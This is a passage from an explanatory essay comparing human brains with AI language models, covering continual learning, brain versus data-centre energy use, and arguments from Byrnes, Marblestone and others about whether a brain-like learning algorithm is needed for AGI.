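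Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. He proposes a thought experiment in which developers train a model on text with no linear algebra, then give it textbooks on the subject. He predicts that it could not build on the ideas, however many notes it made. A transformer processes each word through a fixed number of layers, starting from the first layer every time. Within those layers, the model would have to understand matrices before it could understand eigenvectors, and it would have to repeat this for every word. A student doesn't have to start over with each sentence because her brain changes over weeks of study.

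A commenter replied that a model could write explanations suited to itself, so that its early layers would process each idea quickly the next time. Reinforcement learning could train it to do this. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics, because models' knowledge already covers the relevant fields.

Nobody has run Byrnes's experiment. The proofs that AI produced in 2026 show that models can do highly original mathematics while their weights stay fixed. These proofs don't settle his question, because most of the underlying concepts were in the models' training data.

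*Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) points out that a model can score well on ordinary tests without learning anything from experience. The paper describes a benchmark that measures improvement separately from starting ability and checks whether the improvement lasts when the environment changes. By this measure, a system that rises from 50% to 75% has learned more than one that rises from 80% to 82%, although its final score is lower.

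AI researchers have disagreed about how serious the gap is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a major bottleneck in 2025, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought closing it might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Notes and weight patches have brought a solution closer, but they don't yet give a model what an employee gains from a year in a job.

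This limits what AI can do, especially in long projects that depend on experience nobody has written down. Regular retraining reduces the problem, and it can teach the next version lessons from millions of conversations, far more than one person could have in a lifetime. But a user who needs the model to learn something today still has to wait for that version.

### Twenty watts against a data centre

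A brain that uses 20 watts for 32 years consumes about 5.6 megawatt-hours. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP takes far more. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and it draws roughly 1,400 watts once its share of the server and cooling is included:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) × 1,400 watts = 3.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 100 gigawatt-hours

This figure is more than 17,000 times the brain's total. The figure is too high for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, because they used less computing and newer chips do more work per watt. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, the energy needed to reach a fixed level of ability would fall 17,000-fold in about nine years. So far, developers have mostly used such savings to train more capable models.

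Training also happens only once for all the copies of a model. Spread over 100 million users, 100 gigawatt-hours of training energy is one kilowatt-hour each, which a brain uses in about two days. Running the model can also take little energy. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds. That is less than a person's brain would use if the same answer took ten minutes to write. An AI agent that works for hours can use far more energy than a single text request.

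Overmann attributes much of the brain's efficiency to the fact that at least 99% of its neurons are silent at any moment. He proposes computing inside the memory chips so that data would not have to move back and forth, but this hardware is still hypothetical. The brain's power use is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, though it proves that intelligence can run on very little energy. For AI in data centres, inefficiency raises costs and limits how many copies can run at once. It limits a robot's abilities more directly, because a robot has to carry its own battery.

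### The case for a brain-like algorithm

Byrnes thinks that one discovery could close all three gaps. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. He also points out that humans invented farming, computers and rockets with almost the same brain design that people had on the savannah. He expects engineers to write a program that learns as the cortex does, probably in 5 to 25 years, without emulating anyone's neurons.

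He guesses that training such an AGI from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. These guesses are roughly consistent, since a thousandth of the 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train Google's PaLM is 2.5 × 10²¹, which a card doing 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could finish in about ten months. But they depend on his opinions about what the brain computes, and nobody has built a program that learns this way at anything like that scale.

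Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, argues in an interview with Patel (*Adam Marblestone*) that the brain's reward functions explain its abilities more than its architecture does. A language model's initial training minimises one simple loss, the error in predicting the next word. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the possibility that evolution built many specific cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex on what an animal needs to know.

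The article connects this with Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out more or less blank, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies goals and rewards. For example, newborn babies tend to turn towards face-like patterns. A crude built-in preference like this would give the learning subsystem plenty of practice with faces, without the genes having to encode any particular face. If Marblestone is right, finding the brain's reward functions could help researchers make ordinary networks learn from much less data, and detailed maps of the brain might help researchers find those functions.

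Flapping Airplanes, a company that launched in January 2026 with $180 million from investors, wants to train AI on far less data. Its founders treat the brain as evidence that this is possible, but they don't plan to copy it.

An obvious objection to Byrnes is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. He replied that the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, had stayed open despite a million-dollar prize, and that its proof might still be simple. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. This fits his view that an important discovery can take a long time, but AI's role counts against his expectation that language models would be no more than useful tools in the search for a new kind of AI, much like earlier software. If they can help to solve problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for over a century, they may also find better learning algorithms.

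People who expect scale, better training and automated research to be enough make different predictions from Byrnes. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, is one of the more detailed versions of their view.

| Question | Byrnes | Those who expect the current approach to suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Will language models ever found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue unaided? | No | Yes, with more training |
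| What will it take to train the first AGI? | About one gaming graphics card | A large data centre |
| How much research separates the first impressive version from superintelligence? | 0 to 30 person-years | By his reading of *AI 2027*, millions of person-years, much of it done by AI |
| Could a model learn linear algebra from textbooks alone and extend it? | Not a language model | Perhaps a model in the near future |

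Language models kept improving quickly in 2026 without a new learning algorithm from neuroscience, which favours the second group. Patel, for example, changed his mind. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected AGI within a decade or two and thought that models still lacked abilities the economy needs. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

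Byrnes has not changed his main view. According to a summary of *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he argues that benchmarks reward "book smarts" and hide large gaps in long-term planning and execution. A language model that ran a growing business for years without help would be strong evidence against his view. The view would gain strong support from a small program that learned language from 50 million words, including how to form questions, and then kept learning new skills. If that program succeeded mainly because its developers added built-in rewards to an ordinary network, the result would support Marblestone's explanation in particular.
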